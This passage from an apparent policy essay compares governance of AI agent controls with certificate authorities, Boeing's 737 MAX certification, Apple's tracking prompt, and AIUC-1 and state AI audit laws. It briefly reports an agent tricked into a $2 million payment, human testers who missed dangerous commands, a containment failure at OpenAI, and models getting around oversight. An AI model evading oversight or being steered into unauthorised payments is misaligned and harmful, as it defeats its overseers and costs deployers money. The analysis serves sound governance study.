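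The counterargument is that the vendor doesn't control the risk alone, because only the deployer knows the task, the data and the permissions it has granted. In the example, the vendor couldn't know that a tool for writing software had credentials for a bank account. The company could have supplied test credentials instead, or asked its bank to hold any payment above $5,000. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends precautions of this kind, including transaction caps and read-only access by default. If vendors had to cover every loss, they would also have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, and deployers would have less reason to limit what their agents can access.

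The reply is right about permissions but doesn't justify the present contracts, under which the customer bears nearly everything even when the vendor's own component fails. The two arguments together support dividing the duties by cause:

| Cause of the loss | Who should bear it |
|---|---|
| An update overrides a setting the deployer had pinned | Vendor |
| The classifier misses an attack that the vendor had claimed it would stop | Mostly the vendor |
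| The deployer gives the agent credentials it doesn't need | Deployer |
| The deployer turns off the approval checks | Deployer |
| The vendor loosens a default without adequate notice, and the deployer doesn't react | Both |

The missed attack and the live credentials both caused the $2 million payment, so an arbitrator would have to divide the loss. This is harder than applying a cap and would require good records of which settings were in force and who chose them. But courts already divide losses between careless parties in road accidents, with worse records than agents leave.

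Large customers can negotiate some of the terms that divide liability. Mayer Brown advises them to make sure that it counts as a breach of contract if an agent exceeds its authorised limits. Small firms that accept the standard terms online can't negotiate, so legislation or the courts would have to decide how liability is divided in their case.

Vendors could also take the easier step of giving customers at least 30 days' notice before changing who approves their agents' actions. Anthropic's commercial terms normally require it to give 30 days' notice before changing the contract, but it gave Team customers seven days' notice of such a change, which could cost them far more than most contract amendments. Longer notice would let a small firm decide whether it wants the new default before it takes effect.

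## Earlier cases: web certificates, aircraft certification and Apple's tracking prompt

Contracts and courts mostly decide who pays after an agent has done damage. Preventing the damage depends on someone writing good rules and checking that companies follow them. Other industries have tried leaving that job to private companies. Browser makers have policed the web's security certificates for years, though no law requires them to. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. Apple designed a permission prompt that other companies' apps had to show but its own advertising did not, and competition authorities intervened.

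### How browser makers police certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the computer answering belongs to the bank. The bank proves this with a certificate, a small file that ties its web address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking it to place a code on the site, and then signs the certificate. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers, called the root store. The browser loads the page if an issuer on the list signed the certificate, and otherwise shows a full-page warning.

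A web certificate shows only that the connection goes to the right address. A fraudster can get a valid one for a fake shop at an address he registered. Nvidia's platform, which the company compares to the browser's lock icon, has the same weakness with payments.

Any issuer in the root store can vouch for any website, so one careless issuer can put every website at risk. Issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group with no corporate status, according to its *Bylaws*. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers'. *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022* (Zacharopoulos, 2024) records that 21 issuers and three browser makers (Apple, Google and Mozilla) voted in a May 2024 ballot. With those numbers, eight issuers could have blocked a proposal from the browser makers, and two browser makers could have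 blocked one that all 21 issuers wanted.

Each browser maker controls its own root store, so it doesn't need to win a vote, even though the voting rules look balanced. In 2019 browser makers backed a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about a year, and most issuers voted against it. A few months later Apple announced that its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. The issuers complied because certificates that don't work on iPhones are hard to sell.

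In 2025 an Apple employee proposed cutting certificate lifetimes to 47 days by March 2029. The Greek issuer HARICA had argued that 100 days would give enough security without monthly renewals, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. This time no issuer voted against the proposal. They may have concluded that Apple would make the change anyway, though some also sell software that automates renewals and stand to gain from shorter lifetimes.

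### Three issuers that lost their place

In July 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and produced more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that one to intercept the Gmail connections of around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month but didn't tell the public. The false Google certificate was discovered in late August only because Google had built a list of its genuine keys into Chrome, which showed a warning to an Iranian user, who asked about it on a Google forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its own websites, had to replace its certificates in a hurry.

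Few other websites had their keys built into a browser, so Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a more general way to catch false certificates. Issuers record certificates in searchable public logs, and nobody can delete an entry without being detected. Chrome has required this for all new certificates since April 2018.

The logs helped expose Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers. In 2015 Google found that Symantec employees had issued test certificates for Google's address without permission, and in January 2017 an independent researcher found more improper certificates by searching the logs. That March, Google claimed that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the claim exaggerated and admitted to 127 faulty certificates. It then sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for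 about $950 million.

Chrome finished removing Symantec's old certificates in October 2018, 19 months after Google's announcement. The process took that long because so many websites used them, while the same penalty against a small issuer took days.

Entrust lost browsers' trust without any known attack. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In spring 2024, Entrust had issued more than 20,000 certificates that lacked a required field and had at first refused to revoke them. Chrome stopped trusting Entrust's new certificates after 11 November 2024, and Apple and Mozilla did the same within three weeks, according to the dates in DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*.

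Google designed this penalty to do little harm to websites. Certificates from before the deadline kept working until they expired, and a company could keep trusting Entrust on its own computers. To check whether a certificate met the deadline, Chrome used the date recorded by the public logs, which an issuer can't change, because an issuer can write a false date on the certificate itself. The Chinese issuer WoSign had done this to get around an earlier deadline.

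Wilkinson (2024), Entrust's chief executive, wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood "what led us here". A week later, Entrust said it aimed to get back into Chrome's root store. In early 2025, it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

### Why issuers obeyed, and whom the browser makers obey

This history is good evidence that private companies can enforce rules without a government mandate. The browser makers removed a company for misconduct that had not yet hurt anybody, though no law required them to, and the company accepted that it had fallen short.

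Several conditions made this possible. Outsiders could see the violations in the logs, and many of the rules were precise enough that nobody could argue about whether a certificate complied. A website could replace its certificate with another issuer's in a day or so. Most importantly, the browser makers imposing the penalty earned their money elsewhere, so they would lose very little if Entrust closed. They would lose users' confidence if someone intercepted users' traffic.

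It is much harder to say who the browser makers answer to. Google described the removal of Entrust as its "opinion", and Entrust had no independent body to appeal to. Google has also run its own certificate issuer since 2017, so it was judging a competitor. Users can change browsers, but few choose one for its root store. Changing wouldn't help on iPhones, where Apple's policies keep Chrome from using its own root store. Having several browsers is some protection, since a browser that removed an honest issuer would show warnings on sites that loaded normally in other browsers.

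The European Union tried to take back some of this power in 2024. It revised its electronic identity regulation to require browsers to recognise certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that this could stop browsers from removing a bad issuer, or help a government spy on its citizens. The final text lets browser makers take precautions if they have well-founded security concerns, but they must tell the authorities.

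No one yet plays the role for agent controls that browser makers play for web certificates, deciding which issuers to trust. Nvidia and Microsoft supply the controls, so they are more like the issuers. A bank might take on the browser makers' role by refusing payment orders from agents that don't run in a runtime it trusts. Banks have a reason to do this because they bear some of the cost of fraud, and several large ones acting alike could push a careless vendor out of the market, as browser makers did with Entrust. A bank would need technical proof of an agent's runtime and settings, but chips and signed software can supply much of it.

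The public logs would be harder to copy, because a record of an agent's payments contains business secrets, whereas a certificate is a public document. A public register of security incidents and changes to default settings would be more realistic, though it would reveal much less. Switching would also be slower, because a company that leaves a runtime has to rewrite and retest its policies. The penalty would probably work more as it did with Symantec than with Entrust.

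### How the regulator delegated to Boeing

Unlike the web, aviation has a public authority that can ground any aircraft. No airline can fly a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or a foreign counterpart certifies the design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, and for decades Congress has let it delegate much of the work.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported to the agency. From 2009, a broader authorisation let Boeing choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA, known as authorised representatives. Boeing also paid and promoted them. Its unit had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had around 45.

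The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft from the 1960s. It received an amended certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The review for an amended certificate concentrates on what has changed. One change was larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle with a single sensor.

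Boeing originally intended MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, about four times as far as before. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change. By then the FAA had delegated to Boeing the approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

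The assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), several authorised representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA.

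### The crashes and what investigators found

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day and other countries followed. The FAA was one of the last to ground it, on 13 March.

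JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main causes given in the committee's final report, including production pressure, faulty assumptions and "conflicted representation". Authorised representatives depended for their careers on the company whose designs they approved. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

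Boeing had a strong reason to hurry and to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, participants warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, and proposed describing it as part of an existing system instead. An authorised representative agreed to the proposal.

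The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blamed the FAA, calling its oversight "grossly insufficient". In some cases FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. It is hard to blame delegation alone, because the FAA had not delegated those decisions and still made them in Boeing's favour.

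The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Indonesia's investigators confirmed the faulty assumptions about MCAS but also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response.

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, concluding that the system was sound and that the FAA could not do all the work itself. American passenger airlines also had no major fatal crash from 2009 to 2025, while delegation was extensive. Better pilot training and maintenance probably deserve much of the credit, but the record suggests that manufacturers can sometimes check their own work.

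### The 2020 law and its results

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf.
- These employees can speak to the FAA directly, and supervisors who put pressure on them face penalties.
- The FAA can't delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond.
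- Manufacturers must disclose how any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the crew works and how it can fail.

The law also created a group of outside experts, which reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. The group found that the company's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish employees through pay or furlough rankings. In January 2024, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the new rules for approving designs work.

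Boeing could also lose part of its authority without losing its certificate, unlike a private auditor's client. The FAA took back the final safety sign-off of each new MAX in 2019 and began returning some of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA.

### What aviation suggests for agents

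The MCAS software closely parallels autonomous AI agents. It acted on its own, and its safety depended on a person noticing a mistake in time. Boeing's test pilot needed more than twice the assumed time. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment also fell short of the supervision that manual approval assumed. Anyone who relies on human intervention in a safety case should measure it under realistic conditions. The 2020 law requires the FAA to examine such assumptions before delegating.

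The dangerous version of MCAS also resulted from an expansion of the system during development. Agent controls change far more often than aircraft, and a test of OpenShell 0.1.0 is weak evidence about 0.1.7 if the new version handles requests differently. OpenShell is updated too often for a full reassessment after every release to be practical, so an assessment of an agent control should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a change to who approves actions.

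Delegation goes further in agent controls than it did in aviation. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA, while employees who test an agent control usually answer only to the vendor, and no US agency certifies the control. Giving these employees a direct, protected way to report to a public authority would cost little compared with certification, and it would have helped a Boeing engineer who knew about the ten seconds.

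But a crash is impossible to hide, and international rules provide for a public investigation. Nobody investigates a fraudulent payment that way, and the company that lost the money may prefer to keep quiet. Regulators also know where every MAX is and can ground all of them, while a company can run an agent on its own servers without telling anyone. Requiring approval before use, as aviation does, would be hard to enforce for agents in general, but it seems more workable for a few widely used products or for agents that control dangerous equipment.

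### Apple's prompt and Apple's own advertising

The regulator trusted Boeing to check itself, whereas Apple set a rule for other companies. On 26 April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask permission before linking a user's activity with data from other companies for advertising. The prompt offered two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user agrees, the iPhone gives the app a row of zeros in place of the identifier that lets advertisers recognise the device across apps.

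Many users welcomed the choice, as did privacy advocates such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defended the prompt in *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*. Consent rates after the launch were only 11% to 15%, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), though an industry estimate puts them at 38% in early 2026.

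Apple did not show this prompt for its own personalised advertising because it used data from its own services and did not combine them with other companies' data. But small publishers have no comparable store of data. Apple's separate prompt was also friendlier. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who points out that the button for refusing came first in the prompt for other companies and last in Apple's own.

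Apple often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but it generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. It could therefore gain if publishers switched from advertising to charging users, but they mostly didn't. PPC Land cites a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. Apple more plausibly gained through its own advertising business.

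### The French and Italian decisions

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. According to its *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the goal of protecting privacy but objected to how Apple had pursued it. Consent through Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so publishers also had to show their own. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking but only had to refuse once to block it.

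The second prompt can greatly reduce the number of users who consent. If 60 of 100 users agree to the publisher's prompt and 60% of those then agree to Apple's, only 36 have consented to both.

Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent until iOS 15, and then asked only once. France's data protection authority told the competition authority that, with a small change, Apple's prompt could also collect the legally required consent without weakening users' protection. This was the most damaging evidence against Apple's defence because it came from the agency responsible for privacy.

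Italy followed with a fine of €98.6 million on 22 December 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that Apple had imposed its terms unilaterally from a "super-dominant position" and that the double request was disproportionate to its privacy goals. It said Apple should have let developers get the same consent in one step. Ferrari and Hirst (2025) reported in *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* that the Italian authority ordered Apple to stop the practices at once. The French authority, by contrast, had left it to Apple to find a solution.

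Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). Its French appeal was still undecided after a procedural ruling in April 2026. The two fines together are less than Apple's average daily revenue, so they probably mattered less than the prospect of further orders. In October 2025 Apple had warned that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe.

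### The German settlement

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, did not fine Apple or formally find that it had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's preliminary view but offered changes. In August 2026, these became binding for seven years. An independent trustee will monitor them and hear complaints from publishers.

| | Prompt since 2021 | Prompt under the German settlement |
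|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A warning hand | No warning hand |
| Wording | "Track" | "Link your app activity" with other companies' data |
| Button for refusing | "Ask App Not to Track" | "Reject" |
| Publisher's explanation | One or two sentences | Up to 4,000 characters |
| Consent under privacy law | A separate prompt | The publisher can combine the two |
| Asking again | No | After a year |

Apple then extended the new design beyond Germany. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, from version 27.2 of Apple's software, apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania can show only the new prompt, while developers in the rest of the EU can choose between the new prompt and the standard one. Apps throughout the EU can ask again after a year, even if the user refused.

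Reuter (2026) argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* ("Cartel office obliges Apple to adopt manipulative design") that the settlement weakens a warning that had served users well. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, replied in effect that the aim was to let users make a free and informed decision, whatever the consent rate. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) welcomed the finding that Apple had favoured its own advertising and sees a basis for damages claims.

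Both sides have a point. "Reject" is a clearer label for a refusal than "Ask App Not to Track". But most people won't read 4,000 characters on a phone, and repeating the question every year favours the side that wants users to agree.

### When the vendor's own agent competes

A phone maker could treat AI agents in the same way. It might show a warning symbol and ask the user to confirm every purchase by a rival's shopping agent, but ask only once, during set-up, for its own agent. Each prompt might be sensible on its own. The European decisions suggest comparing the two and asking whether a real difference in risk explains the different treatment. A vendor could prepare for that question by testing its own agent and its rivals' agents against the same attacks and publishing the results.

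The comparison with Apple fits some agent controls much better than others. Apple could impose its prompt because app developers can't reach iPhone users without following its rules. Nvidia's OpenShell favours some coding agents in its built-in policy, but deployers can write their own policy or use another sandbox. Microsoft also sells agents, but anyone can change its toolkit. The danger that vendors will favour their own agents is greatest where they control an operating system or a large shopping platform. Senator Warner's draft would require equivalent access for rival agents in those cases.

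Competition law is a slow remedy. French advertising associations complained in October 2020, before the prompt launched, and the German settlement came almost six years later. If a discouraging prompt drove customers away from a small company's shopping agent, the company might not survive that long. The authority also has to show that the vendor is dominant, which is difficult in a young market.

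Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee safety. The German settlement narrowed the gap largely by softening the prompt for other companies' apps. The phone maker could likewise satisfy a competition authority by dropping the purchase confirmation for every agent, including those easiest to trick. In the Apple cases, privacy law still set a minimum, and the French and German authorities consulted the agencies that enforce it. To set a similar minimum for purchases by agents, a legislature or regulator would first have to decide when a person must confirm them.

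## Private auditors: AIUC-1 and the California and Illinois laws

Insurers can influence which controls companies put on their AI agents by refusing to cover companies that lack them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup built on this idea, launched a private standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. It sells insurance for agents that pass its tests and an outside audit. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, while California will approve and register auditors but not require anyone to hire one. None of these laws requires an audit of the controls on an ordinary company's agent.

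### What AIUC-1 requires

Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly chief operating officer of METR, founded AIUC, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. They developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. They also consulted corporate security chiefs. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, puts the number at more than 60, while Sensiba, a later auditor, puts it at more than 250. Security chiefs decide whether large companies can use an agent, so they know which failures worry customers. The published descriptions mention no similar group representing outsiders whom an agent might harm.

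The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include an alert that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. They also include a third-party test, at least every three months, of how the agent handles requests outside its task. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI in general, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent.

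Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC compares the agent's safeguards with the standard and helps the company fill the gaps. AIUC then runs about 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult scenarios. An auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence, which Sensiba says includes code, settings and logs from the live product. AIUC issues the certificate, repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

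ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced its certificate in February 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced one in May. Auditors can use Fieldguide's platform for AIUC-1 audits, so a flaw in Fieldguide's agents that the tests missed could affect the audits of other companies.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. But AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A vendor could get a certificate for an invoice agent that only drafts payments and then sell a version that sends them. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the audit covered and to see the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on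 safety and society.

### When an insurer can enforce a control

Kvist compares AIUC-1 to the airbags and anti-lock brakes that earn drivers a better insurance rate. He told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. He thinks insurance adapts as the technology changes and gives vendors a financial reason to improve.

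The first policy tied to AIUC-1 covers ElevenLabs' voice agents, for example when an agent gives a customer wrong information. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that "leading insurers" offer the cover but doesn't name them or state the price or coverage limit. Without the price, readers can't tell how much of a discount, if any, the certificate earned.

This approach worked for multi-factor authentication, which, according to Observer, companies adopted to keep their cyber insurance. Break-ins were common enough for insurers to learn from claims, policyholders bore much of the loss, and the control was cheap.

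Some agent controls have the same advantages. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies with invoice agents, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $100,000 to a fraudulent payment. The insurer expects 40 claims a year, or $2,000 per policy. If a one-day hold on payments to new accounts halves the risk, the insurer will probably notice within a year or two that companies using the hold make fewer claims. It can give those companies a $500 discount and still gain $500 on each policy, or refuse to insure companies that don't use the hold.

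Insurers can learn less from claims about rare disasters. If an accident that would cost $10 billion has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any given year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 96%. A control that halved the risk would raise this to 98%, so 20 years of claims would give the insurer almost no evidence of whether the control works.

The size of the loss also weakens the insurer's incentive. If the policy pays at most $100 million, halving the risk saves the insurer an average of $100,000 a year, while saving society as a whole $10 million a year. A control that cost $1 million a year would be well worth having, but the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

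Losses to outsiders are a further problem, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If an insurer had covered OpenAI's July evaluation, it would have had to pay for Hugging Face's losses only if Hugging Face had a good legal claim. Insurance can therefore reinforce liability law but not replace it. The bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make victims' claims easier to win, which would give insurers more reason to ask about a developer's safeguards.

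Observer suggests pooling records of losses caused by AI agents. Banks have done this anonymously for frauds and system failures since 2002 through an association called ORX, whose database contains more than a million events. A similar database for agents would show insurers which controls prevent common losses, but it would contain few or no disasters.

### What the three state laws require

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. The laws differ most in whether anyone has to be audited:

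| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large developers of frontier models | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can audit | A competent third party that the developer picks | Verifiers that the state has designated | Registered auditors only |
| Criteria | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | Methods that the verifier proposes when it applies | State law, with recognised industry standards where they exist |
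| Key date | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 | State must set criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 | Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029 |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | The state's criteria for verifiers | Details of each auditor, but no audit results |
| Protection in court | None | The audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | None |

Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

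### Illinois: auditing a developer's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this requirement and the Act's related duties.

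The Act lists ten topics that the framework must address but lets the developer choose the thresholds and precautions. A developer that promises little can therefore pass an audit more easily than one that promises a lot. Developers can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics can compare the published frameworks, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the promises are good enough.

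The developer must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It can require the auditor to read these documents on site and can forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it can remove trade secrets and security details. The Act entitles the developer to redact the report even when the attorney general asks for it.

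A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and passing an audit doesn't protect a developer from claims under other laws.

The Act covers some agent controls inside AI companies. The framework must address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine the kind of containment that failed at OpenAI in July, to the extent that such a failure could lead to a catastrophe. But the Act doesn't require an audit of OpenShell or Microsoft's toolkit as products, and it places no duties on the company with the invoice agent.

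The quality of the audits will also depend on who is available to do them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise they need. Many people who have that expertise work for the developers or used to. The Act requires the auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest but sets no waiting period before a developer's former employees can audit it.

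### California: approved auditors whom nobody has to hire

SB 813 creates the title of "independent verification organization" for auditors that the state considers competent to assess AI risks. Nobody has to use such a verifier before developing or running an AI system, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for verifiers and procedures for suspending those that mislead it or have conflicts of interest. Each verifier will propose its own tests and methods and report on them every year to the agency and the legislature.

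Earlier drafts were much more ambitious. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have had to revoke the certificate of any product that no longer met their requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

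A later draft dropped the presumption and instead proposed a state AI commission, which at one stage would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. Legislators removed the commission too. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Dropping the presumption gives a developer less reason to pay for a voluntary audit, because a good result is only one more piece of evidence in court. But the presumption would have made a careless verifier much more dangerous, because its mistakes would also have weakened victims' claims. The final version is probably the better choice until the state has seen how reliable the verifiers are.

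AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. From 2029, auditors must register to sell a "covered AI audit" in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Each registered auditor must describe its procedures publicly and keep its evidence for ten years. Its report goes to the client, not the public, and must disclose any important gaps in the evidence. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these requirements.

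The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft. Its representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The objection still applies in part, because the signed law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Registration shows who an auditor is and what it claims to do, but the state expressly declines to endorse the auditor.

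Both California laws could cover agents, since they apply to AI systems as well as models. A company could ask a state-designated verifier to assess its invoice agent, including the sandbox and the spending limit. AB 1405 would apply only if the audit concerned controls needed to comply with state law. An ordinary AIUC-1 audit checks compliance with a private standard, so the auditor probably wouldn't have to register.

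### The proposal for regulatory markets

AIUC updates its standard every quarter, but voters have no say in what it requires. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, which would combine private expertise with public control of the goals of regulation.

A legislature might allow agents that pay invoices at most one unauthorised payment in 100,000. The government would license several private regulators and require every company with such an agent to buy oversight from one of them. One regulator might insist on a strict sandbox, while another might give agents more freedom but compare each payment with the supplier's history. Companies would choose between regulators, which would give the regulators a reason to look for cheaper and less disruptive methods. The government would count the unauthorised payments among each regulator's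 clients and revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the target.

Neither state has created such a market. California has state-approved verifiers, but companies don't have to use them and the law sets no target. Illinois requires companies to buy audits, but it doesn't license the auditors and lets developers set most of the targets.

The proposal works best where the government can measure the outcome. Companies and banks eventually notice most fraudulent payments, so a regulator with poor methods would soon have a poor record. The catastrophes that the Illinois law addresses are so rare that such a regulator could go decades without one, just as an insurer could go decades without a claim. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

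### When the client pays the auditor

Competition for clients can also make private regulators lenient. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors once paid for ratings, but from the early 1970s the agencies increasingly charged the companies and banks that issued the bonds. A bank could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a body set up by Congress.

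Government approval didn't prevent this. The Securities and Exchange Commission had formally recognised the main agencies since 1975. This increased demand for their ratings, because many investors could hold only bonds that those agencies rated highly, but it didn't make the ratings more accurate. A 2006 law gave the commission more power to supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods.

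AIUC has more roles than the rating agencies had. It writes the standard, helps the client meet it, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The vendor picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. If AB 1405's independence rules applied to AIUC, helping clients fill gaps could disqualify it, because that law bars auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed or implemented for the client.

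AIUC's founders reply that the company has reason to test strictly because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This is a good argument if AIUC bears a large share of those losses, which would put it in a better position than the rating agencies. But AIUC announced that other insurers provide ElevenLabs' cover. If they pay the claims while AIUC earns a fee on each policy, AIUC gains from certifying more agents, and a bad one mainly harms its reputation. AIUC could settle the question by publishing how much of each loss it bears.

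Illinois's law and SB 813 both forbid paying auditors based on the result of the audit. Illinois's law also bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. AB 1405 bars people from auditing a client while seeking a job there, or within a year of leaving a job there that involved the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, but the signed law doesn't.

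These rules don't remove the auditor's incentive to win repeat business. Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. An unfavourable report wouldn't reduce this year's fee, but it could cost the auditor $1.6 million in future fees. There are so few large developers that the auditor couldn't easily replace one. The Illinois Act fines developers but not auditors, so it gives auditors little reason to fear being lenient. The outside auditors in the White House accord could face the same pressure from developers that Boeing's representatives faced from their employer.

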